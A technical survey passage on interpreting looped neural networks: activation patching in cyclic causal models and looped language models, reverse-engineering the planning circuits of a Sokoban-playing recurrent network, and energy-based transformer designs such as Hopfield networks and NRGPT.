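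Deleting the other component instead lowers the state by 8.3, and deleting both lowers it by 9. The two separate losses add up to 16.3, more than the whole state, because each component's contribution feeds the other on the next pass. Ablation scores for shared weights therefore don't measure each component's share of the answer.

A deletion can also destabilise the network. If the feedback of 0.9 came from components contributing 1.2 and −0.3, deleting the second would make the state grow by more than 20% on every pass. Accuracy would collapse, which would show that the network depends on the component but not that the component holds any part of the answer. Deleting a weight also doesn't show when the component matters. To find that out, an experimenter has to block the component's output on one pass at a time without changing the weights.

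### Causal models with cycles

Much of the theory behind patching assumes that causes come before their effects and that effects never feed back into their causes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of a network. They treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each variable from others. The algorithm is faithful if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

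Their definition of a causal model allows cycles. A solution is any assignment of values that satisfies all the model's rules at once. An acyclic model has exactly one solution, while a cyclic model can have several or none. But they define interchange interventions, their formal version of activation patching, only for acyclic models.

They also show how a cyclic description can summarise an acyclic one. Bubble sort passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Their detailed model has separate variables for every pass and no cycles. Merging the successive values at each list position into one variable gives a cyclic model with an equilibrium. If they then keep only the value on which each position settles, the model maps an unsorted list to a sorted one. This last model can't represent a one-off patch, because it has no variable for the list after any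 individual pass. An experimenter who describes a network only by its fixed point faces the same limit.

Bubble sort also repairs some changes and keeps others. If the list has settled at 1, 2, 3 and someone swaps the first two numbers, the next pass swaps them back. If someone replaces the 2 with a 5, the list settles at 1, 3, 5, because the algorithm keeps no copy of the original list.

For cyclic models, the theory of interventions comes from Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*. They study interventions that replace a variable's rule with a constant, as an experimenter does by clamping an activation to a chosen value. One of their examples, without its noise terms, is

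$$x_1 = x_2, \qquad x_2 = x_1 + x_3, \qquad x_3 = -x_1.$$

The only solution is $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = 0$. Clamping $x_3$ to 1 leaves the equations $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_2 = x_1 + 1$, which cannot both hold. Clamping $x_2$ to 1 as well restores a solution, in which all three variables equal 1.

If the equations had no solution, a settling network would never come to rest. Suppose each pass moves the three numbers halfway to the values that the equations give. The unclamped network then settles at zero from any start, with a spectral radius of about 0.88. With $x_3$ clamped to 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ soon rise by 0.25 on every pass, without limit, because $x_3$ can no longer respond to them and keep them from growing. Adding a constant to $x_3$ on every pass would leave the Jacobian unchanged and only move the fixed point. The Jacobian of the variables that remain free is therefore worth checking before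 clamping, and in this example its spectral radius is exactly 1.

Another of their examples has two solutions:

$$x_1 = x_2 - x_2^2 + e^2, \qquad x_2 = x_1.$$

Both variables can equal $e$ or $-e$. When $e = 0.5$, a network that applies these rules repeatedly approaches 0.5 from nearby states and moves away from −0.5. The equations alone don't capture this difference, so predicting an intervention's effect also requires knowing the starting state and how the network searches for a solution.

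According to Bongers and colleagues, one can treat a whole loop as a single component if the loop has a unique output for every value of its inputs. The tanh unit meets this condition when $x$ is above 0.53 or below −0.53, but not in between.

### What unrolling costs

Unrolling a looped network for a fixed number of passes removes the cycles, so there is always exactly one solution and the standard definition of patching applies. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) describes a patch in an ordinary transformer as a push concentrated at a single depth and token. In an unrolled loop, a held change is a series of such pushes, one per pass.

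The drawback of unrolling is that there are many more parts to explain. A block of four layers with 16 attention heads each has 64 heads and 2,016 possible pairs of heads. Unrolled for eight passes, it has 512 heads and 130,816 pairs.

The pairs matter because a patch's effect depends on what the other components are doing. Vaidyanathan and Arbour (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the standard measure of a component's effect also includes its interactions with other components. In a well-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2, they found that these interactions made some components look unimportant and others look more important than they are. The interactions are negligible if the network behaves almost linearly between the original and the patched activations. This is true of a small push near a stable fixed point but not of a patch that moves the state into another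 basin.

Copies of the same head on successive passes are especially likely to interact, because a later copy may be able to repeat an earlier copy's computation. Blocking both copies might then change the answer even if blocking either one alone does not.

### Patches that later passes undo

The clearest comparison of one-off and held changes in looped language models comes from Wang and Reid. They used questions whose answers depend on an unstated concept, such as a country. In the state, they exchanged that concept's direction for another's and counted how often the answer changed to match. An ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, changed its answer in 42% of 192 trials. The results for Ouro-2.6B depended on which of its four passes they edited:

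| Passes edited | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |

Editing three passes is also a larger intervention than editing one, so these percentages alone don't prove that Ouro repairs its state. The answers' ranks during the run are better evidence, because they show later passes undoing an edit that had worked at first. When an edit on pass 2 failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 by the end of that pass, then fell to rank 44 by the end of pass 4, while the original answer returned to first place.

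Edits on pass 4 also failed, because the original answer already ranked first and the edit raised the new answer only to rank 11. No later pass could have undone the change, so one-off patches can fail by coming too late as well as by being corrected.

Holding the change helped more with some topics than others. About 30 of 48 swaps between countries succeeded in each condition. For animals, 24 succeeded when Wang and Reid edited all three passes, compared with 9 for pass 2 alone and 6 for pass 4 alone. They repeated the experiments on a version of Ouro with further training in reasoning and again found that edits had to cover all the remaining passes.

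The number of directions removed also matters. When Wang and Reid removed a single concept's direction on pass 2 alone, all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they removed the ten directions that best described each state, only six did. Removing ten random directions left 87–97% of answers intact across the models, so the damage did not come just from removing ten dimensions. Ouro could apparently rebuild one missing concept from the rest of the state, but not all ten of the directions that best described it. The first experiment alone would have suggested that nothing important happens on pass 2.

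In Huginn, only edits near the end had much effect. Editing the last of three groups of passes worked exactly as well as editing all three, while editing only the second group changed 3% of answers. This fits the earlier finding that Huginn keeps recomputing its answer from the input. It could also be because the directions Wang and Reid used are reliable only within about two passes of the state they were fitted to. Huginn also answered only 44% of these questions correctly without any edits, which limits what the test can show.

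Weakening the input that Huginn receives on each pass had an effect that resembled a threshold. Multiplying the input by 0.75 left the next word unchanged for at least seven of eight prompts. Multiplying it by 0.25 changed the word for all eight, even when applied only to the last four of 16 passes. The experiment did not test whether the state had entered another basin.

Steering can succeed at one task and fail at a similar one. When Wang and Reid replaced the concept a model was about to name, the substitute reached the model's top five words in 98% of cases for Huginn and 80% for Ouro. When they added a concept the model had not been working with and asked it to report that concept, Ouro named it 31% of the time, but none of the 97 concepts they tried in Huginn reached even the top 100 words. Failing to steer a looped model with new content is therefore weak evidence that the direction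 represents nothing in the model.

### Patches that last

In small models that follow chains of facts, a single patch can redirect everything that comes after it. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, studied a six-pass model, trained by Kohli and colleagues, that had memorised relations between entities. Each question gave a starting entity and ten relations to follow. The researchers found the furthest entity that their probes could decode reliably, then patched the state at that entity's position using another question with the same remaining relations:

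$$h' = h + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h).$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the directions that the probe uses to identify the entity, so the rest of the state stays as it was.

A single such patch on any of passes 2 to 5 produced the donor's answer in 79–97% of cases, 68 to 82 percentage points more often than patches of the same size in random directions. On pass 1, random patches already produced the donor's answer 51% of the time, so the result there is less specific. One pass after a patch on any of passes 2 to 4, probes could usually decode the next two entities on the donor's chain, and sometimes the third. The donor's answer almost never appeared before pass 5, so the model seems to have worked through the new chain instead of copying an answer from the patch.

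Massoli and colleagues also used donors that had reached the same entity through different relations. Patches from these donors left the original answer unchanged more than 99.5% of the time, which is good evidence that the patched directions carry the entity's identity rather than other information from the donor question.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found similar lasting effects in three-layer looped transformers, but the timing of the donor state mattered. They took the vector for an entity from the pass on which the model had just computed it, and again after further passes. The output layer still decoded the older vector to the correct entity 97% of the time. But when they patched each vector into a later position, the score for the correct next step was 0.65 with the fresh vector and only 0.04 with the older one. Adding a single direction to the older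 vector raised its score to 0.70. A patch can therefore fail because the donor state comes from the wrong stage, even when it contains the right information.

These models also did little to repair their own mistakes. In one design, Liang and colleagues found no sustained recovery after the first wrong entity in a chain. On questions much longer than those in training, that design got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When the researchers replaced the state at the answer position with one from the same pass of a shorter matching question, it got 83.6% right. The model could still use the relations it needed, but it could not restore the damaged state on its own.

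Receiving the input again on every pass doesn't explain which networks undo patches. Huginn receives it and recomputes its answer, but Ouro undoes patches without receiving it again. The design that failed to recover from errors also receives the input on every pass, as did the models of Zhou and colleagues, in which one patched vector changed every later result.

The tasks may be a better explanation. A model can recompute "Italy" from the words "shaped like a boot" in a single pass. In a chain of ten facts, the current entity depends on all the earlier steps, so a model that loses it would have to start again with few passes left. On this account, a network repairs whatever it can recompute in the remaining passes. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving one model both kinds of question.

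### A protocol for patching a loop

The experiments support a few rules for testing causes in looped transformers:

1. Make the change once, on each pass in turn, and then hold the same change from each pass onward. Record the state and the leading answers after every pass. Wang and Reid could tell an undone patch from a late one only because they had these records.
2. Match donor runs by how far they have got with the task, as Massoli and colleagues did, and not just by pass number.
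3. Compare each patch with random ones of the same size, width and duration, and with donors that carry the same content but reached it by another route.
4. Vary the size of the change and the number of directions it covers, and look at individual runs for jumps. Use gradients only for changes small enough that actual patches confirm them.
5. Release held changes before the last pass. Holding a direction that the output layer reads until the very end may simply write the answer into the output. If the new answer survives after the release, the network has carried it forward by itself.

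There seem to be no published patching experiments on deep equilibrium models, and the first rule needs changing for these models. A one-off patch only gives the solver a new starting guess. If there is one fixed point and the solver finds it, the patch has no effect, even if the patched activation is important. The experimenter has to add the change $d$ to the equation itself and solve $z = f(z, x) + d$, then repeat the search from several starting states in case the altered equation has more than one solution or none.

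## Reading a planning algorithm from the weights of a Sokoban-playing network

Patching can show that a state causes an answer, but not how the next pass uses that state. Researchers have to read the weights of the update map to find that out. The most detailed attempt was made on a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network keeps a plan in its state, and extends and corrects it from pass to pass.

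### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels used here have four boxes on a board that is 10 × 10 including the outer wall.

The network follows a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues called DRC(3,3). Each of its three layers keeps 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. Each layer updates its channels with kernels, which are 3 × 3 grids of weights. A kernel computes a square's new value from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. On each pass, the network receives the picture of the board and runs the three layers in order. It makes three passes per move and carries its state over to the next move.

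In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a version with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels. They rewarded it for placing boxes and finishing levels, and gave it a small penalty for every step. They did not give it the rules or a simulator to plan with.

The network plays better with more passes, up to a point. When Taufeeque and colleagues showed it the opening position for six extra steps before its first move, it solved 81.3% of medium-difficulty levels instead of 76.6%. The input stays the same during those steps, so for those 18 passes it is a settling network in the strict sense. Beyond 16 extra steps, its success rate dropped slightly.

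The network also gets extra passes on its own by walking in circles before it touches a box. Giving the network six extra steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it replaced much of the circling with standing still.

### Probes find a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained another network of the same design and probed it for the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given only the 32 numbers at a square did nearly as well as probes also given the numbers at neighbouring squares, so the plan's layout matches the board's. The plan became more accurate over 15 extra passes. In pictures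 of the decoded plans, paths seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses this plan by adding probe directions to the state to steer the agent onto a longer route than it would normally take. They repeated most of each edit on every step. Depending on the layer, the edits worked in 90–99% of levels for the agent's own route and in 56–81% for a box's route. Random directions worked in 28–34% of levels for the agent's route and 4–32% for a box's route.

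In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes that could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. But they found no sign that the network scores rival plans, and they suggested, with low confidence, that it doesn't search among them. The probes located the plan but didn't show how one pass turns it into the next plan.

### Channels that hold future moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the 2024 network and inspected its channels one at a time. Many had a simple meaning. A "box-right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The channels are shifted by up to two squares relative to the board, but they line up once this is corrected for. The researchers labelled all 96 by hand:

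| Type of channel | Number | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the agent will leave a square |
| Combined paths | 29 | Planned moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly the targets |
| No label | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three types make up the 59 "path channels". Some are short-term and hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while others are long-term and hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push, and the short-term channel for the earlier push keeps the later one from becoming active too soon. Once the agent has made the earlier push, the later one moves into its own short-term channel.

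Taufeeque and colleagues tested which channels store the plan by erasing the information that a group of channels carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute those channels from the board and the rest of its state. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

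This experiment measures memory rather than importance. The eight next-action channels are among the 37 others, but they control the agent's next move almost completely. The network can afford to lose their old values because it works them out again on every move. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by editing channels at 10,000 points in play to make the agent choose a different move:

| What they edited | Success rate |
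|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement only | 86.3% |
| Agent movement only | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The score for agent movement is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. For box movement, channels beat the probe by only about 4 points, with a margin of error of more than 2 points on each figure. Since this gain in control is small, the main benefit of reading channels directly is that researchers can inspect each channel's incoming weights. A probe direction mixes many channels, some of which are merely correlated with the plan. In the 2024 study, sparse autoencoder features for the agent's next move matched it less well than single channels did.

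Some of the labels are weak. When Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activity from the positions of objects and the moves that followed, the average correlation was 66% for box-movement channels, 48% for combined paths and 40% for channels without a label. So almost half of the path channels fit their description only slightly better than unexplained channels fit the same features. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because a model this simple can't capture plans that the network considers and then drops.

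### How the kernels build a path

Each layer updates its channels $h$ through several gates:

$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}}).$$

Here $c$ is a second memory, $\odot$ multiplies grids square by square, and the kernels compute $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$ from the board and the previous channels. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each part with its average value at the start of every move. Replacing $f$ lowered performance by 3% and replacing $c$ lowered it by 21%, while replacing $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$ left the network unable to solve any level. They therefore concentrated on $i$, $j$, $o$ and $h$, which simplifies the analysis but leaves out $c$, which the network needs to solve a fair number of levels.

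In the kernels, they found a procedure for building paths:

1. Kernels that read the picture start short path segments beside the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. "Plan-extension" kernels lengthen each segment by one square. Forward kernels copy activity from a square to the next one in the channel's direction, and backward kernels copy it to the square before.
3. Turn kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight kernels, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight on.
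4. Negative values at walls, targets and boxes stop the segments from growing too far.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 6. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5. The box-right channel starts active at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, next to the target. The first extension adds squares 2 and 4, and the second adds square 3. Extending only from the box would take four extensions instead of two.

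The extension kernels encode part of the game's rules, namely that a push to the right moves the box one square to the right. The network learned this from rewards alone.

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension kernels and a similar pattern of competition between directions in four more networks trained from different random seeds. They labelled those channels automatically, using a method that only partly matched their manual labels on the original network (an F1 score of 73.7%, where 100% is a perfect match). Averaging the kernels also makes them look tidier than they are individually. Most of the individual box-down kernels shown in the paper differ from the ideal pattern, often because they are shifted or include an extra square or two.

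### Dropping one path and choosing another

The kernels that extend a path can also erase it. In one 20 × 20 level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the kernels that extend a path straight are stronger than those that turn it. The path later turned and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the path until the other branch at the junction became more active. That branch then met the path coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

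They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned move had suddenly faded next to a negative square. Making the negative square positive prevented the fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels but only 49% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower rate to short-term channels also turning negative for other reasons, such as losing to a rival direction.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier network, from the same line of research, that used only this kind of pruning. The network marked dead ends as negative and spread the mark back to each junction until only the correct path remained.

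If two good paths remain, short-term channels for different directions compete at each square. Each channel strengthens itself and inhibits the others, with average weights of about 0.5 and −0.2 after training. Without the gates and other connections, two rival activities $a$ and $b$ would change as follows:

$$a \mapsto 0.5a - 0.2b, \qquad b \mapsto 0.5b - 0.2a.$$

Starting from 0.6 and 0.5, the two values become 0.20 and 0.13, then 0.074 and 0.025, and then 0.032 and −0.002. A small initial lead is enough to suppress the smaller value in three steps. In the real network, other connections keep the larger value from fading as well. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good paths, both paths stayed active.

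The shorter path usually wins this competition, but only because it tends to connect first. To show this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished plans, one for a route of 13 moves and one for a route of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer plan had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter route.

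This may explain why the 2024 study found no scores for rival plans. The network compares directions at each square, so it may never compute a total for a whole plan. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk on this work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the mechanism "sort of a value function" and present the network as a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Whether that label fits depends on how much one requires of a search, but the network does build alternative plans, abandon some and act on the one that remains.

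### Strengthening the plan on larger boards

The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its output layer accepts no other size. For larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with a small probe that chose the same action as the original layer 78% of the time. The network could then solve the 20 × 20 level with the dead end, but not the 30 × 30 or 40 × 40 versions. Its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares.

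Multiplying the state-update kernels by 1.2 let the network solve the 40 × 40 level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed results show that 1.2 worked and that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere became chaotic.

A calculation shows why the range is narrow. Suppose a path keeps 80% of its strength with each new square, so that about 0.1% is left after 30 squares. Multiplying the kernel by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves about 29% after 30 squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 raises the 80% to 112%, so both the path and any error would get stronger with distance.

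The researchers used the path channels to diagnose the fading and chose a remedy that worked, which is good evidence for their account. It's weaker evidence for the extension kernels in particular, because strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well than strengthening all the kernels that update the state.

### Why shared weights helped

A typical training level takes about 30 moves, or 90 passes. Unrolled, these passes make 270 layers that share three layers' worth of weights. The same kernels are applied on every pass and at every square, so researchers need to work out only once how a kernel extends a path to the right.

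The 2024 study also tested a network that has no memory between moves and nine blocks, each with its own weights. Probes applied to all its layers together decoded its plan about as well as the recurrent network's (F1 of 84.5%), but the best single layer reached only 63.9%. Different layers probably work out different parts of the plan, so explaining how the plan develops could require a separate analysis of each block. Taufeeque and colleagues have not tried to read that network's weights.

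A channel can have different meanings on different passes, even though the passes share the same weights. One channel marks the agent's position on the first pass of each move, and on the last pass it indicates that the agent will move left.

### What made this network unusually readable

The network was easier to interpret because it is small, about a hundredth the size of GPT-2 small, which is itself tiny by current standards. Its channels are also laid out like the Sokoban board, so a person can recognise a path in them. A language model's state has no such layout. Even so, 21 channels remain unexplained, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't say what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving a wall or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

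The network also receives a new board after every move, so its update map changes every three passes. When the agent moves, the kernels that process the board image use its new position to delete the move it just made from the plan. The studies measured the plan's quality but not the residual, so it's unclear whether the state would reach a fixed point if the board stayed the same.

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (September 2026), Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained Sokoban agents that make one pass through the network per move and carry their state forward to the next move. A two-layer agent started with a less complete plan than a four-layer one, but caught up over the next few moves and played almost as well. Some of the planning can therefore take place across moves, while the agent is acting, as well as within a single move.

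Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, instead used a looped transformer that keeps no memory between moves. It makes up to 16 passes over the same board, stopping when its choice of action has almost stopped changing. Between the first pass and the sixteenth, probes' accuracy at predicting the next push of an optimal solution rose from 50% to 75%. For the sixteenth push ahead, it rose only from 27% to 30%. In levels it solved, the network used about six passes when one push remained and more than ten when 19 remained. In levels it failed, the number of passes had no clear relation to the number of pushes left.

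This looped transformer is closer to the language models discussed earlier because it uses attention and receives the same input on every pass. But the evidence comes from probes, so it resembles what researchers knew about the older network before they read its kernels. Rusch and colleagues did not edit the state to test whether the decoded plan guides the agent, and they did not trace how the weights build it.

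## Energy functions and what they explain

Taufeeque and colleagues had to label 96 channels by hand before they could explain how the Sokoban network plans. An energy function assigns a single number to a network's state. If every update lowers that number, researchers might be able to use it to explain the network's output without tracing each step. How well this works depends mostly on whether a person specified the energy function or the network learned it.

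### A landscape written in the weights

In a Hopfield network, the energy is a formula in the weights. Each unit $s_i$ is either 1 or −1. To store a pattern $\xi$, set the weight between each pair of units to $J_{ij} = \xi_i \xi_j$. The energy is then

$$E(s) = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

Each pair of units lowers the energy by 1 if their values match or differ as they do in the pattern, and raises it by 1 otherwise. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) has six pairs, so its energy is −6. Flipping the first unit gives (−1, 1, −1, −1). Three of the six pairs are then wrong, so the energy rises to 0.

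To update a unit, the network adds up the weighted values of the other units, $h_i = \sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij} s_j$, and sets the unit to the sign of the sum. For the flipped unit, $h_1 = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3$, so it becomes 1. The other three units already match the signs of their inputs. The network has restored the pattern, and the energy has fallen from 0 to −6.

Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, gives the proof that this always works in the same direction. Changing one unit from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ changes the energy by

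$$\Delta E = -(s_i' - s_i)\,h_i.$$

The new value has the same sign as $h_i$, so the change in energy can't be positive. There are only finitely many states, so the run must eventually stop.

The formula also reveals an unintended minimum. Reversing every unit leaves all the products $s_i s_j$ unchanged, so (−1, −1, 1, 1) also has an energy of −6. A designer can see this spurious fixed point without running the network.

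The energy doesn't determine which of the two minima a run will reach. For example, the state (−1, −1, −1, −1) has an energy of 2 and differs from each minimum in two units. From there, the network ends at the stored pattern if unit 1 updates first, and at the opposite pattern if unit 3 does. If all four units update at once, as the entries of a looped transformer's state do, the network alternates between (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1, −1) forever, and the energy stays at 2. The proof doesn't rule this out because it only covers updating one unit at a time.

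It also requires symmetric weights. In *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle*, Spisak and Friston (2025) analyse noisy networks with asymmetric weights and find that, under certain assumptions, the asymmetric part moves the state along contours of equal energy. Two such networks with the same energy function can therefore go through their states in different orders.

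With several stored patterns, each weight is a sum of contributions from all of them, so no single weight contains a readable copy of any pattern. If the weights are divided by the number of units $N$, the energy is, apart from a constant,

$$E = -\frac{N}{2} \sum_\mu m_\mu^2,$$

where the overlap $m_\mu$ is 1 if the state equals pattern $\mu$ and near 0 if the two are unrelated. A state can lower this energy by resembling several patterns at once. A majority vote of three random patterns overlaps each of them by about 1/2, which gives an energy of $-3N/8$, compared with $-N/2$ for a true memory. Dehghani notes that such mixtures can be stable, and that other minima resemble no stored pattern at all. Recall of random patterns breaks down above about $0.138N$ patterns, or 55 in a network of 400 units. Hopfield published the formula in 1982, but this limit came from later work in statistical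 mechanics, so even a fully known energy can be hard to read.

### From stored patterns to attention

Dense associative memories replace the square in that sum with a steeper function, which favours a close match to one pattern over partial matches to several. With a fourth power, the three-way mixture is only 3/16 as deep as a true memory, instead of 3/4. According to *Hyperspherical Energy Transformer with Recurrent Depth* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2025), the number of patterns a network can store then grows as a power of $N$, or exponentially for some functions, rather than in proportion to $N$.

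One version for continuous states $x$ has the energy

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_\mu \exp(\xi_\mu^\top x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^\top x.$$

With a single stored pattern, the only minimum is the pattern itself, so the unwanted opposite disappears. The matching update is

$$x \;\mapsto\; \sum_\mu \text{softmax}_\mu(\xi_\mu^\top x)\; \xi_\mu.$$

This update is the attention step of a transformer, with the state as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values. Suppose the network stores (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the state is (1, 1, −1, 1). The patterns' dot products with the state are 2 and −2, which the softmax turns into weights of 98.2% and 1.8%. The new state is the weighted average of the patterns, (1, 0.96, −0.96, −1), so one update almost completely restores the first pattern.

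The match is less close for a language model. Hu and colleagues point out that the formula describes one state moving among fixed patterns, whereas in self-attention all the tokens move at once and each is a pattern for the others. A transformer layer also contains more than attention. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats each half of a layer as a single gradient step on an energy, but says that the link to memory and the guarantees of convergence are unclear outside attention.

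### Scoring a candidate and improving it

In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to compute the energy instead of writing the energy function by hand. The transformer takes a context $x$ and a candidate output $\hat{y}$ and returns a single number, the energy $E_\theta(x, \hat{y})$. For text, the candidate is a probability distribution over possible next tokens. It starts as random noise, and the model improves it by gradient descent on the energy. Each step runs the whole transformer forwards to get the energy and then backwards to get the gradient. Training compares the final candidate with the real next token and adjusts the weights by backpropagating through all the steps. At test time, the model can also start from several random candidates and keep the one that ends with the lowest energy.

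As data, parameters and other resources increased, these models improved at a rate up to 35% higher than a standard transformer's. One model had slightly worse perplexity than the standard transformer on the training text (33.4 against 31.4) but better perplexity on three of four other tasks, including school maths problems (43.3 against 49.6). Extra steps and candidates improved perplexity by up to 29%. The largest models had about 800 million parameters, but the extra steps and candidates were tested on models with about 6 million, not counting word embeddings.

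Gradient steps work well only on a smooth landscape. Gladstone and colleagues therefore added random noise to the steps, varied the step size and the number of steps, and kept a buffer of earlier candidates so that training could continue improving them. To see what each measure contributed, they removed one at a time and recorded how much extra computation improved perplexity on a bracket-matching task:

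| Training | More steps | More steps and best of several candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed step size | −1.5% | 0.2% |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| No noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |

Varying the step size mattered most. The noise and the buffer added little to the combined result and made longer runs from a single start less useful.

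### Layers derived from an energy

In an Energy-Based Transformer, an ordinary transformer computes the energy. Other designs start from a formula for the energy and derive the layers from it, so that running a layer lowers the energy. *Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses attention layers designed to minimise an energy that represents the relationships between tokens. The design suits tasks such as filling in missing parts of an image, where every token can influence every other. Predicting text requires each token to ignore later ones, and with that restriction the energy is no longer guaranteed to fall.

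Hyper-SET, a model by Hu and colleagues, has an energy function with two terms. The first is lowest when the tokens point in different directions within certain subspaces, and the second is lowest when each token lines up with some of a set of learned directions. Minimising the first term and then the second produces an attention step followed by a feedforward step. Hyper-SET solved 54.7% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 49.3% for a looped transformer using the same number of passes.

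Hu and colleagues call the model interpretable by design because each component has a precise function. Their evidence is the derivation, plus plots showing the energy falling and the tokens spreading out. In one subspace, the average angle between tokens rose from about 70° to nearly 90°. The plots looked much the same for Sudoku and for classifying photographs, so they can't explain how the network does either task. The energy also has no term for the rules of Sudoku, such as a count of repeated digits. Its formula explains why the layer is structured as it is, but what the network has learned is in the directions and subspaces, which Hu and colleagues did not interpret.

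NRGPT adapts the approach to language. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, give each token $A$ its own energy $E_A$, which depends only on that token and earlier ones. Every pass applies

$$x_A \;\mapsto\; x_A - \eta\,\frac{\partial E_A}{\partial g_A},$$

where $g_A$ is the token's vector after normalisation and $\eta$ is a matrix of step sizes. They prove that a token's energy falls if $\eta$ has a suitable form and all earlier tokens have stopped moving. The first token therefore settles first, then the second, and so on. Until its predecessors settle, a token's energy can rise as well as fall. A version that learns $\eta$ freely doesn't have to descend at all, and the versions with the guarantee are not necessarily the best performers.

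On web text, with blocks of the same width, NRGPT had a prediction loss of 3.47, close to the 3.45 of a looped transformer without an energy. An ordinary 12-layer transformer with more parameters reached 2.92. When each model had about 125 million parameters, NRGPT's loss was 3.30, the looped transformer's was 3.08 and the ordinary transformer's was 2.93, so requiring the block to follow an energy clearly raised the loss at that size.

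There seems to be no published circuit-level study of an energy-based language model. The closest work uses the energy as a measurement. For example, *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) tests whether NRGPT's energy at each word predicts how long people take to read that word.

### What researchers gain from an energy

An energy can separate two kinds of error. Suppose a network gives a wrong answer. A researcher can feed it the right answer as a candidate and compare the energies. If the right answer has the lower energy, the search failed to reach it, and more steps or new starts may help. If the wrong answer has the lower energy, the landscape itself is at fault and better searching will make matters worse. The comparison works even for answers that the network would never produce by itself. (Ordinary language models can also score any given text by its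 probability, so the advantage is greater for images and plans.)

Running the search from many starting points can also reveal competing minima. If there is a written goal, a researcher can check whether the energy function ranks candidates in the same order as the goal does.

The Jacobian becomes simpler too. For plain gradient descent with a fixed step size $\alpha$, it is

$$J = I - \alpha H,$$

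where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. This matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and no push can grow by more than the spectral radius in one pass. Near a stable minimum, every small push therefore shrinks on every pass. In the Tiny Recursive Model, by contrast, some pushes grew at first even at finished states. NRGPT does not share this symmetry, because later tokens respond to earlier ones but not the other way round.

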